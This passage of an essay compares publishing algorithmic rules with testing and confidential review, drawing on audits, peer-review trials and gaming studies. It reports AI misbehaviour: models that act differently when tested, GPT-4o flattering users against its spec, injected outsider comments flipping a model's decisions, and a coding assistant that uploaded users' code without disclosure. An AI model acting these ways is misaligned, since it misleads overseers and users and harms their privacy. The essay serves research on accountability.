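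The Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems, which include many that score credit or decide on benefits. That duty matters more for most decision models, but it hasn't taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

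The code of practice is voluntary, but CSET explains that developers have a strong incentive to sign it, because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act. Its strictest chapter covers only the most advanced models. Under Measure 7.1 of that chapter, a developer must send the AI Office a report that includes a behaviour specification. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, lists the four things it must contain:

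- the principles that the model should follow;
- how the model should rank different kinds of principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- the system prompt.

The American guidance for government buyers leaves the system prompt optional, so the European list is more demanding on this point. Chan thinks developers should include the prompt for each of their own products that uses the model, since one model can have several prompts. The prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chatbot, for example, contained an instruction about political questions that was missing from the version for outside programmers. He doesn't think developers must explain how to resolve every conflict between principles, because OpenAI's Model Spec alone has more than 800 pairs that could clash. They would need to cover only the conflicts that significantly affect large-scale risks.

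Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if the public needs it to assess or reduce those risks, so the AI Office can read much that outsiders can't. But confidential reviewers can also depend on public information. To catch omissions, Chan suggests comparing a developer's specification with its advertisements, and its system prompts with those that outsiders have extracted and released. If outsiders couldn't probe the model, reviewers would have less to check the developer's account against.

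The code also has a narrow purpose, which is to address dangers such as cyberattacks, models that escape human control and help with weapons. If a benefits office typed the wrong savings limit into its own system prompt, Measure 7.1 would not bring the mistake to the AI Office's attention.

### Judging a model by its decisions

Confidential reviewers still read rules, and a rule's text may not show what it does. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A lender's rule might apply the same criteria to everyone but rely on records that reflect decades of unequal treatment. On this view, the way to find the problem is to examine which applicants get loans.

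The best-known example is an audit of a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The score didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

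Sicker patients usually cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. If two people each need $10,000 of care, and one gets only $7,000 because she has trouble reaching a doctor, a perfect prediction of cost makes her look 30% less needy. She would have to need about 43% more care to get the same score as the other patient.

The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then worked with the manufacturer on a score that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced this measure of bias by 84%.

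The mistake was choosing cost as the target, so a published specification that named it might have alerted health economists. But predicting cost was common practice and looked reasonable to experts, and it took patient records to show how much harm it did. Britain's liver score supports both publishing rules and testing decisions. A patient group saw the danger of the five-year cap by considering how the score worked, while researchers needed simulated patients to expose the problem with how it handled cancer.

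Testing can also work when the owner is lying. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test, which is run on rollers in a laboratory. Engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars without needing to see Volkswagen's code, by fitting them with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, generally stayed within the limit.

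In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the code used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of a company designing software to defeat its regulator's tests.

Advocates of publication can reply that a competent reader of the code might have asked why an emissions program used the position of the steering wheel. But that reader would have needed the real code rather than Volkswagen's description of it, because a false description can defeat both publication and confidential review. Carmakers selling in the United States already had to tell the regulator about software that reduces emissions controls, and Volkswagen left this software out of its disclosure.

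### What tests can miss

Random tests can easily miss an honest mistake that affects few people, just as they can miss a narrowly rigged rule. A model that gets all 3,000 test cases right could still make nearly 1,000 mistakes a year if it decides a million cases a year.

Testing every kind of case is rarely possible. Thirty yes-or-no questions about an applicant have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and Kroll and colleagues note that testing reveals little about cases that differ even slightly from the ones tested. They consider testing much more powerful if the tester can see how the program works. If the code treats all adults alike and all children alike, the tester needs to test only one of each. This is a strong argument for open rules over testing alone, though it applies equally well if only a confidential reviewer sees the code.

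A tester also has to know the right answer, and often nobody does. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Doctors can't observe how long a patient with a new liver would have lived without it. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the score with health only because they had detailed medical records, which most outsiders can't get. For a savings limit, the law determines the right answer, not the data, so the tester still has to read a rule.

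A test that finds unequal treatment may not explain it. Kroll and colleagues observe that a program may treat two similar people differently because someone wrote a special case for one of them, because they fall on either side of an ordinary boundary, or because the model is very sensitive to small changes. The test results could look the same in all three cases. A special case might be deliberate manipulation, so an investigator would want to see the rule and the record of who wrote it.

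Systems that behave differently under test are the hardest to deal with. The official tests of Volkswagen's cars failed because they were predictable, and a regulator's tests of a lender could fail for the same reason if the lender knows which invented applicants the regulator will send. Language models may create this problem even if their developers don't cheat. Chan warns that as models become more aware of their situation, it could become harder to get them to show the behaviour that testers are looking for. He also notes that tests may miss faults that appear only in extremely long conversations.

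Testers can reduce the risk by choosing cases in secret, changing them often and measuring real use. The Boston researchers measured real use by plotting their hospital's daily alert counts.

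## Whether reviewers find the fault when they can read the rules

Publication and confidential review both depend on a reader noticing that a rule is bad. The earlier comparison between one specialist and thirty casual readers used invented chances of 30% and 1%. Several experiments have measured how often real readers notice mistakes, and the histories of a few well-known systems show who found the faults and how long it took. Reading alone seems to be a fairly weak check, but readers do better when they can compare the rule with something else.

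### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In the first, 1,250 American online workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a model. The model was a simple formula, much like a points system, that added a certain amount for each feature, such as a bathroom or a square foot. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the final price. The formula used either two features or eight. All the versions gave the same price for each apartment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from what they could see of the model.

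The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. The amount it added per bathroom presumably suited ordinary apartments but was too high for a second bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices better, so they evidently understood it. But people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the two bad prices than people who saw only the result.

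The second experiment used prices closer to the American average and got much the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Among those who didn't get it, people who saw the formula again did worse than the others, but the message essentially eliminated the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

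These participants were not property valuers, and they had not been asked to review the model. They were using it for another task, like a doctor who sees an alert in the middle of an appointment. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a specialist who sits down to examine a rule would do. But they are evidence against relying on doctors to catch bad rules when a hospital displays the logic next to each alert. A note that the patient is unusual might help more, as might asking doctors for their own judgement first.

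### Errors planted in scientific papers

Peer review of scientific papers is a closer comparison, because the reviewers are experts whose job includes finding mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers, some of whom had been trained. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

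Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Other researchers have planted errors in the same way, and *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that no reviewer in these studies found every error and some found none.

An editor may not be able to solve this by adding reviewers, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, independently of the other reviewers, three reviewers would together spot about 64% of the errors, and ten would spot 97%. But suppose each reviewer has a 57% chance of spotting each error in one half and no chance of spotting the rest. The average reviewer still finds 29%, but three together find only 46%, and no number of them will find more than half.

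The *BMJ* results look more like the second case. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed a bias in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed out this bias, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the study's context, such as how it fitted with what was already known.

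Reviewers may find more or less than 29% of the faults in a set of rules. A paper runs to thousands of words, and its reviewers also have to judge whether the work is interesting and new. A rule may fit on one line, and a reviewer can often run it on a test case, which she can't do with a clinical trial. But many faulty rules fail because of something outside their text. The wording of the cyclosporine alert, for example, would not have reminded a reader that the drug also comes as eye drops. The trial is a good reason not to assume that a rule is sound just because three qualified people have read it.

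### Three systems that outsiders examined

In 2011 New York City's medical examiner began using its own software, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in criminal cases. When a sample contained DNA from several people, the tool estimated how strongly the DNA pointed to a particular suspect. State experts had approved the method. For more than five years, defence lawyers asked without success to have the source code examined, while the laboratory used the tool in over 1,300 cases.

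In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert, Nathan Adams, read the code on condition that he kept it confidential. He found a function that could drop some of the DNA data from the calculation without notifying the user. The laboratory had added it after the state's approval, so the method in use differed slightly from the one the earlier reviewers had approved. The laboratory defended its results. The following year, ProPublica, a news organisation, persuaded the judge to lift the restrictions and published the code.

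Other researchers could then measure the function's effect. Matthews and colleagues reported in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* in 2019 that it affected 104 of the 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It also made the tool more likely to implicate people whose DNA was not in the sample. A single confidential reviewer had found the fault, which supports confidential review, but nobody outside the case could find out how serious it was until publication.

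Switzerland's experience in 2019 is the best test of how well a crowd of reviewers can find faults. Federal rules required Swiss Post to disclose the source code of its new internet voting system before any canton used it. Swiss Post let people read the code if they registered and accepted its terms, and a copy soon circulated more widely. It also invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks. More than 3,000 people signed up, but none broke into the electronic ballot box.

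Meanwhile, three specialists, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, were reading the code. The system was supposed to produce a mathematical proof that nobody had altered the votes while it shuffled them. In March they showed that an insider could change votes and still produce a proof that looked valid. Other cryptographers found the same flaw independently. According to Swiss Post, reviewers had already noticed it in 2017, but Scytl, the company that supplied the software, had not corrected it completely. Swiss Post had therefore lacked somebody to check the correction. The specialists then found another weakness, which also affected an older version that four cantons were using. That version had passed official certification, but Swiss Post withdrew it before the national vote in May.

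The hackers and the specialists were looking for different things. The hackers attacked a running system from outside, where they would not see an insider's trick. Three people who knew what a sound proof looks like found the fault that the other 3,000 people missed, so the number of people who sign up for a public review is a poor measure of its quality.

The third system's rules were public from the start. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also intercepts other people's communications. Academic cryptographers soon showed that the method's output was not quite random. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in a short conference talk that anyone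 who had chosen two constants in the standard in a certain way could hold a secret key for predicting the method's output.

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of having such a key, and they couldn't have proved it from the text. Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had already described the danger in a patent application in 2005, before NIST published the standard. Strong evidence that the NSA had acted deliberately came only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

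Publication let outsiders find the suspicious feature quickly, in about a year, but they could show only that someone might have rigged the method. To establish whether anyone had, they needed to know who chose the constants and how. A model specification should record this kind of provenance. With Practice Fusion's pain alert, too, the emails revealed what a reader could not find in the rule.

All three cases are famous because somebody found a fault. Nobody keeps a list of systems whose faults careful readers missed, so we can't tell from these cases how often review succeeds. They also concern software that had powerful critics or technical prestige, and few outside experts would spend a month reviewing a hospital's alert about blood tests.

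### Language models as reviewers

Software doesn't get bored reading dull rules, and researchers have tried using language models as reviewers. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, started from 500 real bugs in widely used programs. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, each bug's description and the existing code, and asked it to write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the repaired program must do. Three other instances of a language model then acted as hostile auditors and voted on whether the specification was good enough.

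One way the auditors tested a specification was to look for a wrong program that satisfied it. Suppose a benefits office specifies only that the software must never pay anyone with savings above £10,000. A program that pays nobody satisfies this specification. An auditor who produces such a program has shown that the specification is too weak. Nobody has to trust the auditor's opinion, because separate software checks whether the program satisfies the specification.

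The auditors rejected between 39% and 54% of the specifications, depending on which of three formal languages Claude wrote them in. The reasons were lopsided:

| Fault in the specification | Share with this fault, averaged over the three languages |
|---|---|
| It left out part of what the bug report required | 42.5% |
| A correct program would fail it | 13.1% |
| A wrong program could satisfy the parts it covered | 3.9% |

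The search for loopholes therefore accounted for few of the rejections. Far more often, Claude had specified some of the program's behaviour correctly and left out the rest. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it stated the savings limit precisely but forgot the list of exemptions. A reader would find nothing wrong with the limit itself and would have to compare the rule with the law to see that something was missing.

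The auditors were themselves language models, so their verdicts could have been wrong, but Ma and colleagues have some evidence that they were not. In another part of the study, Claude wrote both a specification and a repair for each bug, and the auditors judged the specification without seeing the repair or its test results. They rejected 92% of the specifications when the repair had failed its tests and 51% when it had passed, so they were evidently detecting something that mattered. The 51% is harder to interpret. Some of those specifications may have had real gaps that did no harm in that instance, and other rejections may have been false alarms.

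When a stronger model repeated the audit, its three separate votes on each specification agreed closely. This is less reassuring than agreement between three people, because copies of one model may overlook the same things. The paper describes the verdicts as evidence, not proof.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to turn descriptions of programming puzzles into formal specifications. The software accepted a specification if it passed a set of test cases and a review by several language models. Two of the researchers then read 100 accepted specifications, without knowing which model had written each one, and found that ten were wrong.

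All ten described the right answer but left out a limit on the inputs, such as the range of a number or the format of a time. A benefits rule would have this fault if it calculated every adult's payment correctly but left out the condition that it applied only to adults. The automatic tests missed these errors because random inputs rarely fall just outside a forgotten limit. Twenty of the specifications went to both reviewers, who agreed on every one, including the two that were wrong. For each error, the reviewers had to give an input that the specification wrongly allowed, so that anyone could check their verdict.

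Another part of the work compared a human reader with mathematical proof. Each specification had two versions, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run on test cases, and the team tried to prove that the two always agree. One researcher also compared 300 of the specifications with the original puzzles. Between them, the reader and the proofs exposed 14 faulty specifications:

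| Who or what exposed the fault | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The reader only | 9 |
| The reader and the proofs | 3 |
| The proofs only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the reader caught, both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the puzzle, so they agreed with each other and the proof succeeded. The medical adviser who labelled her own test cases created the same problem, because any mistaken belief in her rules would also be in her labels, and the tests couldn't expose it.

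One of the two faults that the reader missed was in a formula that looked correct. The software grouped the formula's terms differently from the way a person naturally would, so the specification rejected every possible answer. Expertise in the subject would not have helped much. The test cases didn't expose the fault either, because the computer never ran the version that contained it. The reader caught three of the five faults that the proofs exposed. This is a better rate than the *BMJ* reviewers managed, but five is a very small number, and a puzzle is much shorter than a scientific paper.

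Both studies used programming tasks with a clear description of what the program should do. Clinical and benefits rules often have no such description, or several that conflict. A language model could probably compare an alert with a published guideline and list the differences, and a hospital could afford to do this for every alert. But the model might not notice that a drug list includes the wrong eye drops, and neither study tested anything like this.

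### What makes a fault easier to find

General training for reviewers seems to make little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials varied a good deal. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

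Adding a reviewer with different knowledge looks more promising. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial in which some papers got a statistician as well as the usual clinical reviewers, and concludes that the statisticians improved the papers. The trial measured the quality of the papers rather than the number of errors caught, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which more reviewers of the same kind kept finding the same half of the errors. For an alert about heart drugs, a cardiologist and a pharmacist would probably find more errors than two cardiologists. But neither the cardiologist nor the pharmacist would have known that someone had changed amiodarone's internal code at the Boston hospital, so the review would also need a person who maintains the database.

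Reviewers also need time. In the *BMJ* trial, they spent a little under two hours on each paper on average. The trial didn't compare short reviews with long ones, so we don't know how much a longer review would have helped. But the average suggests that when independent experts are said to have reviewed a model's rules, they may have spent only a few hours on them.

A list of specific questions can make up for some lack of experience. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After a short online course, each used an online tool to judge one paper on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome. They judged an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process and 4.5 expected from random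 guessing.

The comparison may make the tool look slightly better than it is, since the usual reviewers probably did not work through the same nine points. Still, the questions have to be part of the review task itself. Cochrane found that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably has little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

Most of the nine points are about whether a paper leaves out something it should include. Omissions were also the most common fault in the specifications that Claude wrote, and were the fault in all ten bad specifications that the human reviewers found. The omissions in medical rules suggest some similar questions for a reviewer to answer in writing: which forms of the drug the rule covers, what the software does if a field is blank, and which patients the rule should never apply to. The question about blank fields would have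 caught the change that silenced Boston's lead-testing alert, if someone had asked it afterwards.

A reviewer can answer such questions only if she knows what the rule is for. In the *AUXSPEC* study, the reader had the original puzzle and so could catch errors that the proofs missed. Reviewers of Practice Fusion's pain alert could have used the CDC guideline in the same way. Publishing each rule's purpose and supporting evidence with its code would therefore help reviewers more than publishing the code alone.

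Worked examples also help, especially cases just inside and just outside each limit. For the anaesthetic alert, these would include a patient at 95 hours, another at 97, and one who had lidocaine only on the skin. The doctors who wrote the alert would probably have judged the last case correctly at once if someone had asked them about it. People who did not write the rule should supply some of the examples.

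Finally, reviewers need a reason to look for faults. Adams was working for a defendant who faced prison, and the hostile auditors in *SWE-PROOF* had instructions to break each specification rather than give a general opinion of it. Publication can attract people with their own reasons, such as defendants, rivals or patient groups, whom an owner picking confidential reviewers might never think to invite. But most rules will not attract anyone. If a hospital gave each of its 400 alerts the two hours that a *BMJ* reviewer spends on a paper, the review would take about 800 hours, or 20 weeks for one full-time pharmacist. The hospital would probably have to pay for that work whether or not it had published the alerts.

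## Whether people exploit published rules

Once a rule is published, the people it applies to can read it as well as reviewers can. Critics of publication warn that some of the people it applies to will game it. Researchers have measured how people respond when they learn a rule.

### When it pays to change a score

Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 50. A place is worth 10 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 2 per point. An applicant at 47 needs three more points, which cost 6, so she comes out 4 ahead. An applicant at 44 would have to pay 12 for something worth 10, so he does nothing. A person below the pass mark gains by moving if:

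benefit > cost per point × points needed

Here that means everyone who scores above 45. Once people know the rule, no one scores between 45 and 50, and many people score exactly 50. An investigator can look for this pattern without having to catch any individual.

If everyone faces the same cost, the programme can correct the problem by raising the pass mark to 55. The applicants who can reach the new mark are exactly those whose original scores were above 50, so the right people get in. But someone who started at 52 now has to spend 6 to get a place she already deserved.

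No pass mark works as well if some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others. Suppose the mark is 50 again, and each extra point takes one applicant 1 unit of effort and another applicant 4. The first can get in from a score of 41 with 9 units of effort. The second, who starts at 47, is rejected because three more points would take her 12 units, which is more than admission is worth to her. The programme then accepts the weaker candidate because he can raise his score more easily.

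### Gaming and real improvement

Changing behavior to satisfy a rule can be good. A student who studies because she knows what the exam covers ends up knowing more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, exclude such cases from their model of gaming for this reason. They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. These people do have the savings, even though they are responding to the lender's rule.

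Other changes affect only what people report. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people underreported ownership by 16%, apparently to look less wealthy. They were no poorer than before, so their answers became a worse guide to who needed help.

Gaming can even make a rule more accurate, if it is easier for the people a programme wants to reach. A well-paid worker gives up more income than an unemployed person by standing in a long queue for food aid, so willingness to queue is some evidence of need. But this is an exception, and a programme that relies on it makes poor people spend time proving their need.

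### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could get social benefits. Local officials organised interviews about each family's housing, education, income and household members, and a program from the central government turned the answers into a score. City residents with scores of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

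Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years. Before 1998, the researchers could not distinguish any jump at 47 from chance. They also calculated scores from ordinary household surveys, where nobody gained from looking poor, and found no jump at 47.

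Officials, rather than families, seem to have done much of the cheating. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk handled all the interviews. In the simple model, these people would have stopped at 47 to save money, but an official who types in the answers can make a large change as easily as a small one.

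Camacho and Conover found around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. In most cases the recorded score matched the answers in the file, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed most of the cheating. The match also suggests most of the cheats changed the answers rather than overwriting the final score.

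Politicians had a reason to help, because benefits could win votes. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It seemed smaller where more people read newspapers and where more community organisations could watch local government, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence suggestive.

The government didn't release the formula at random, so the timing can't prove that the release caused the cheating. Families were also learning during these years that they needed a low score, not just an interview, to get benefits. Still, the jump appeared exactly at the cut-off and soon after officials got the formula, which is hard to explain without the release. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate from the same researchers that the cheating cost 7% of the national health and social security budget.

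In Colombia, which is usually cited as a warning against disclosure, the government gave the formula to the people who controlled the data. Families would have found it much harder to invent 45,000 interviews. If the government had also published the formula and the number of people in each town who scored just below 47, a local newspaper might have noticed the pattern years before two economists did.

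### An experiment with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) used an experiment in Nairobi to measure how much accuracy a published rule loses compared with a secret one, which the Colombian records can't show. More than 1,500 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as how often they called or texted. The app imitated lenders in Kenya that calculate credit scores from such data.

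The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant had a high income. Some people, chosen at random, saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn by changing their behaviour. Sending more texts doesn't raise a person's income, so any response to the offer was gaming.

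In an earlier stage, the researchers had paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to learn how costly each change was. They assumed that the cost grows with the square of the change:

cost = ½ × *c* × *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the change, and *c* is a number that is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, list *c* for every behaviour they tested. Their estimates imply these costs, which include the trouble as well as the money:

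| Change in one week | Approximate cost to the participant |
|---|---|
| Send ten more texts | 2 cents |
| Receive ten more texts | 2 cents |
| Make ten more calls | 24 cents |
| Receive ten more calls | 56 cents |
| Get texts from ten more people | $3 |

If a formula pays *w* cents for each extra call or text, a person adds more until the effort of the next one, valued in cents, equals *w*. This happens at *d* = *w* / *c*, where *d* is the number of extra calls or texts and *c* is how much the effort rises with each one. The standard formula for high income took away about 0.4 cents per text sent and added about 0.6 cents per call made. The model therefore predicts that a typical person who knows the formula will send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one or two more calls.

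A builder who expects this can choose a better formula. For a single behaviour, the usual method picks a starting amount *a* and a weight *w* to minimise the average of:

(*y* − *a* − *w* · *x*)²

where *y* is the payment the person ought to get and *x* is her normal behaviour. The researchers' method replaces *x* with *x* + *w* / *c*, the behaviour they expect once she knows the formula. For high income, this cut the penalty per text from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents and left the reward for calls almost unchanged.

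Averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to predict, the typical error in payments was:

| Formula | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to allow for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23%. When the redesigned formula was shown to participants, its error was 9.3% larger than that of the secret standard formula, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 18%. A builder who has to publish a formula can therefore avoid more than half of the added error by designing it for publication.

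These figures may not apply to other rules. Phone use predicted income and intelligence very poorly even when nobody was gaming the formulas, which had at most three inputs. Lenders that use bank records would probably lose less to gaming, because repaying a debt costs much more than sending a text. But participants could earn only about $10 a week, and people would probably try harder to get a mortgage.

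People also varied in their ability to game, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A rule that people can game may reward skill at gaming, as in the example of the two applicants.

### Whether secrecy protects

In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy made the formulas harder to exploit while it lasted. Participants who couldn't see a formula often guessed wrong about how to benefit from it. Across all the formulas, about 61% of their estimated changes in behaviour lost them money, compared with about 26% among those who could see the formula. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to tell from chance, but the difference is large.

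The pass mark example shows how uncertainty about a rule deters gaming. Suppose an applicant thinks the secret mark is equally likely to be any of the 20 whole numbers above her score. Each extra point costs 2 and raises her chance of a place by one in 20, which is worth only 0.5, so she doesn't try to raise her score. If she can narrow the mark down to four numbers, each extra point is worth 2.5, and gaming becomes worthwhile again. Secrecy protects the programme only while she can't estimate the mark well from friends, consultants or earlier applications.

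To limit what people could learn, the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge after she had seen a formula for the same characteristic. But a lender can't control what its customers tell one another. Insiders may also know the rule from the start, and then secrecy mainly hides it from honest applicants and journalists.

Owners of secret models often retrain them as people's behaviour changes. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues (2020), a model that learned only from the latest round of behaviour kept switching between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake, and never settled on one. The researchers chose this example to show how retraining can fail, so it doesn't show how often retraining fails.

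Outsiders may be able to change a model's decisions without knowing how it works. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested typed decision models, which read a description of a case and return only a probability, a choice or a score. Such a model might decide whether a customer's complaint goes to a manager. They added comments, labelled as coming from outsiders, that were supposed to contain no new facts about the case. The comments changed 75 of the 216 decisions that a model called Jev had got right, or 34.7%. A separate check found possible rule-breaking in the comments for ten of these decisions, and not counting those ten changes lowers the figure to 30.1%. On five other models, the comments changed between 47% and 67% of correct decisions.

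The attackers could send cases to the model and see its answers but not its workings, so keeping the workings secret did not protect the model. However, they knew the exact question and the correct answer, and could try up to 100 times per case. An applicant who gets one attempt and doesn't know the question would probably do much worse. The cases also came from public tests, such as reading questions and film reviews, not from real applications. The study is strong evidence that hiding a model's code isn't enough to protect it, but it doesn't show that hiding a threshold is useless.

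Wang and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. The software runs the model again without the outsiders' comments and uses the second decision. If the software labels each comment's source correctly, an attacker who knows all about this check still can't get past it by writing a cleverer comment. But an outsider who points out a real mistake can't change the decision either, so a benefits office that used this defence would need staff to read such comments and correct the record.

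### When the objection has force

How much gaming matters depends partly on who the rule applies to and whether they want to defeat it. Publishing Boston's thyroid alert would have carried almost no risk of gaming, because neither the patient nor the doctor gained anything by avoiding a blood test. By contrast, a tax authority's audit rule applies to some people who are trying to hide their income. The person who enters the data may also have something to gain, as the Colombian officials did.

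Whether people exploit a published rule also depends on what they control and how easily they can change it. A claimant can move savings into a relative's account, but the office can ask for bank statements, which makes the move harder to hide. If a feature is easy to fake and hard to check, its owner should consider dropping it or giving it less weight, because people may learn that the model uses it even if nobody publishes the rule.

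Finally, the owner may be able to publish a rule's purpose and withhold the exact trigger:

| Rule | What people could fake | What the owner could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's blood test alert | Very little, and they have no reason to | Everything |
| A savings limit for a benefit | Where they keep their money | Everything, with checks on bank records |
| A credit score based on phone use | Texts, cheaply; calls, less cheaply | A formula designed to allow for gaming |
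| A tax authority's choice of audits | What they put in their returns | The purpose and the kinds of data, but not the exact trigger |

A benefits office could announce that it looks more closely at claims with unusually high rent for the area, without saying how high. Readers could still object that the rule would single out people in a neighbourhood where rents had just jumped. They couldn't tell whether someone had typed the wrong threshold, so the office would need a confidential reviewer to check it.

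Keeping the threshold secret is easier to defend if it only selects people for a closer look. A claimant whom the office checks and clears loses some time but doesn't need to know the exact threshold. If the threshold decides whether she gets the benefit, she needs to know it to plan her finances and to contest a refusal. The office would then have to publish it and deal with gaming by checking what people report.

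## Whether the published rules are the ones that run

Publishing a benefits office's savings limit helps claimants only if the office's software applies that limit. Otherwise, reviewers will approve a rule that the office doesn't use. New York's DNA tool had a similar problem, because the laboratory added a function after state experts had approved the method. Checking that the published rules are the ones applied is harder still with a language model, because even an exact copy of the model's instructions doesn't determine what it does.

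### How a document and a system come apart

A published document can be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use and doesn't cover customers who connect their own software to the model. Even so, of the eight developers that the institute examined in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their leading models.

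Even if the document is complete, a programmer can implement it wrongly, or the system can change while the document stays the same. Boston's thyroid alert failed because someone changed a drug's internal code. Training can also change a language model so that it no longer follows its published rules. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users more, contrary to the company's own Model Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*), a fault nobody could have found by rereading the Model Spec.

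A company can sometimes change what a program does without changing the copy that people have. Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, runs on a programmer's own computer. *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab found it was copying whole projects, including their past versions, to xAI's cloud storage. In one test on a 12 GB project, the request to the model took about 192 KB, while the upload reached 5.1 GB. The documentation didn't mention the uploads, and turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop them.

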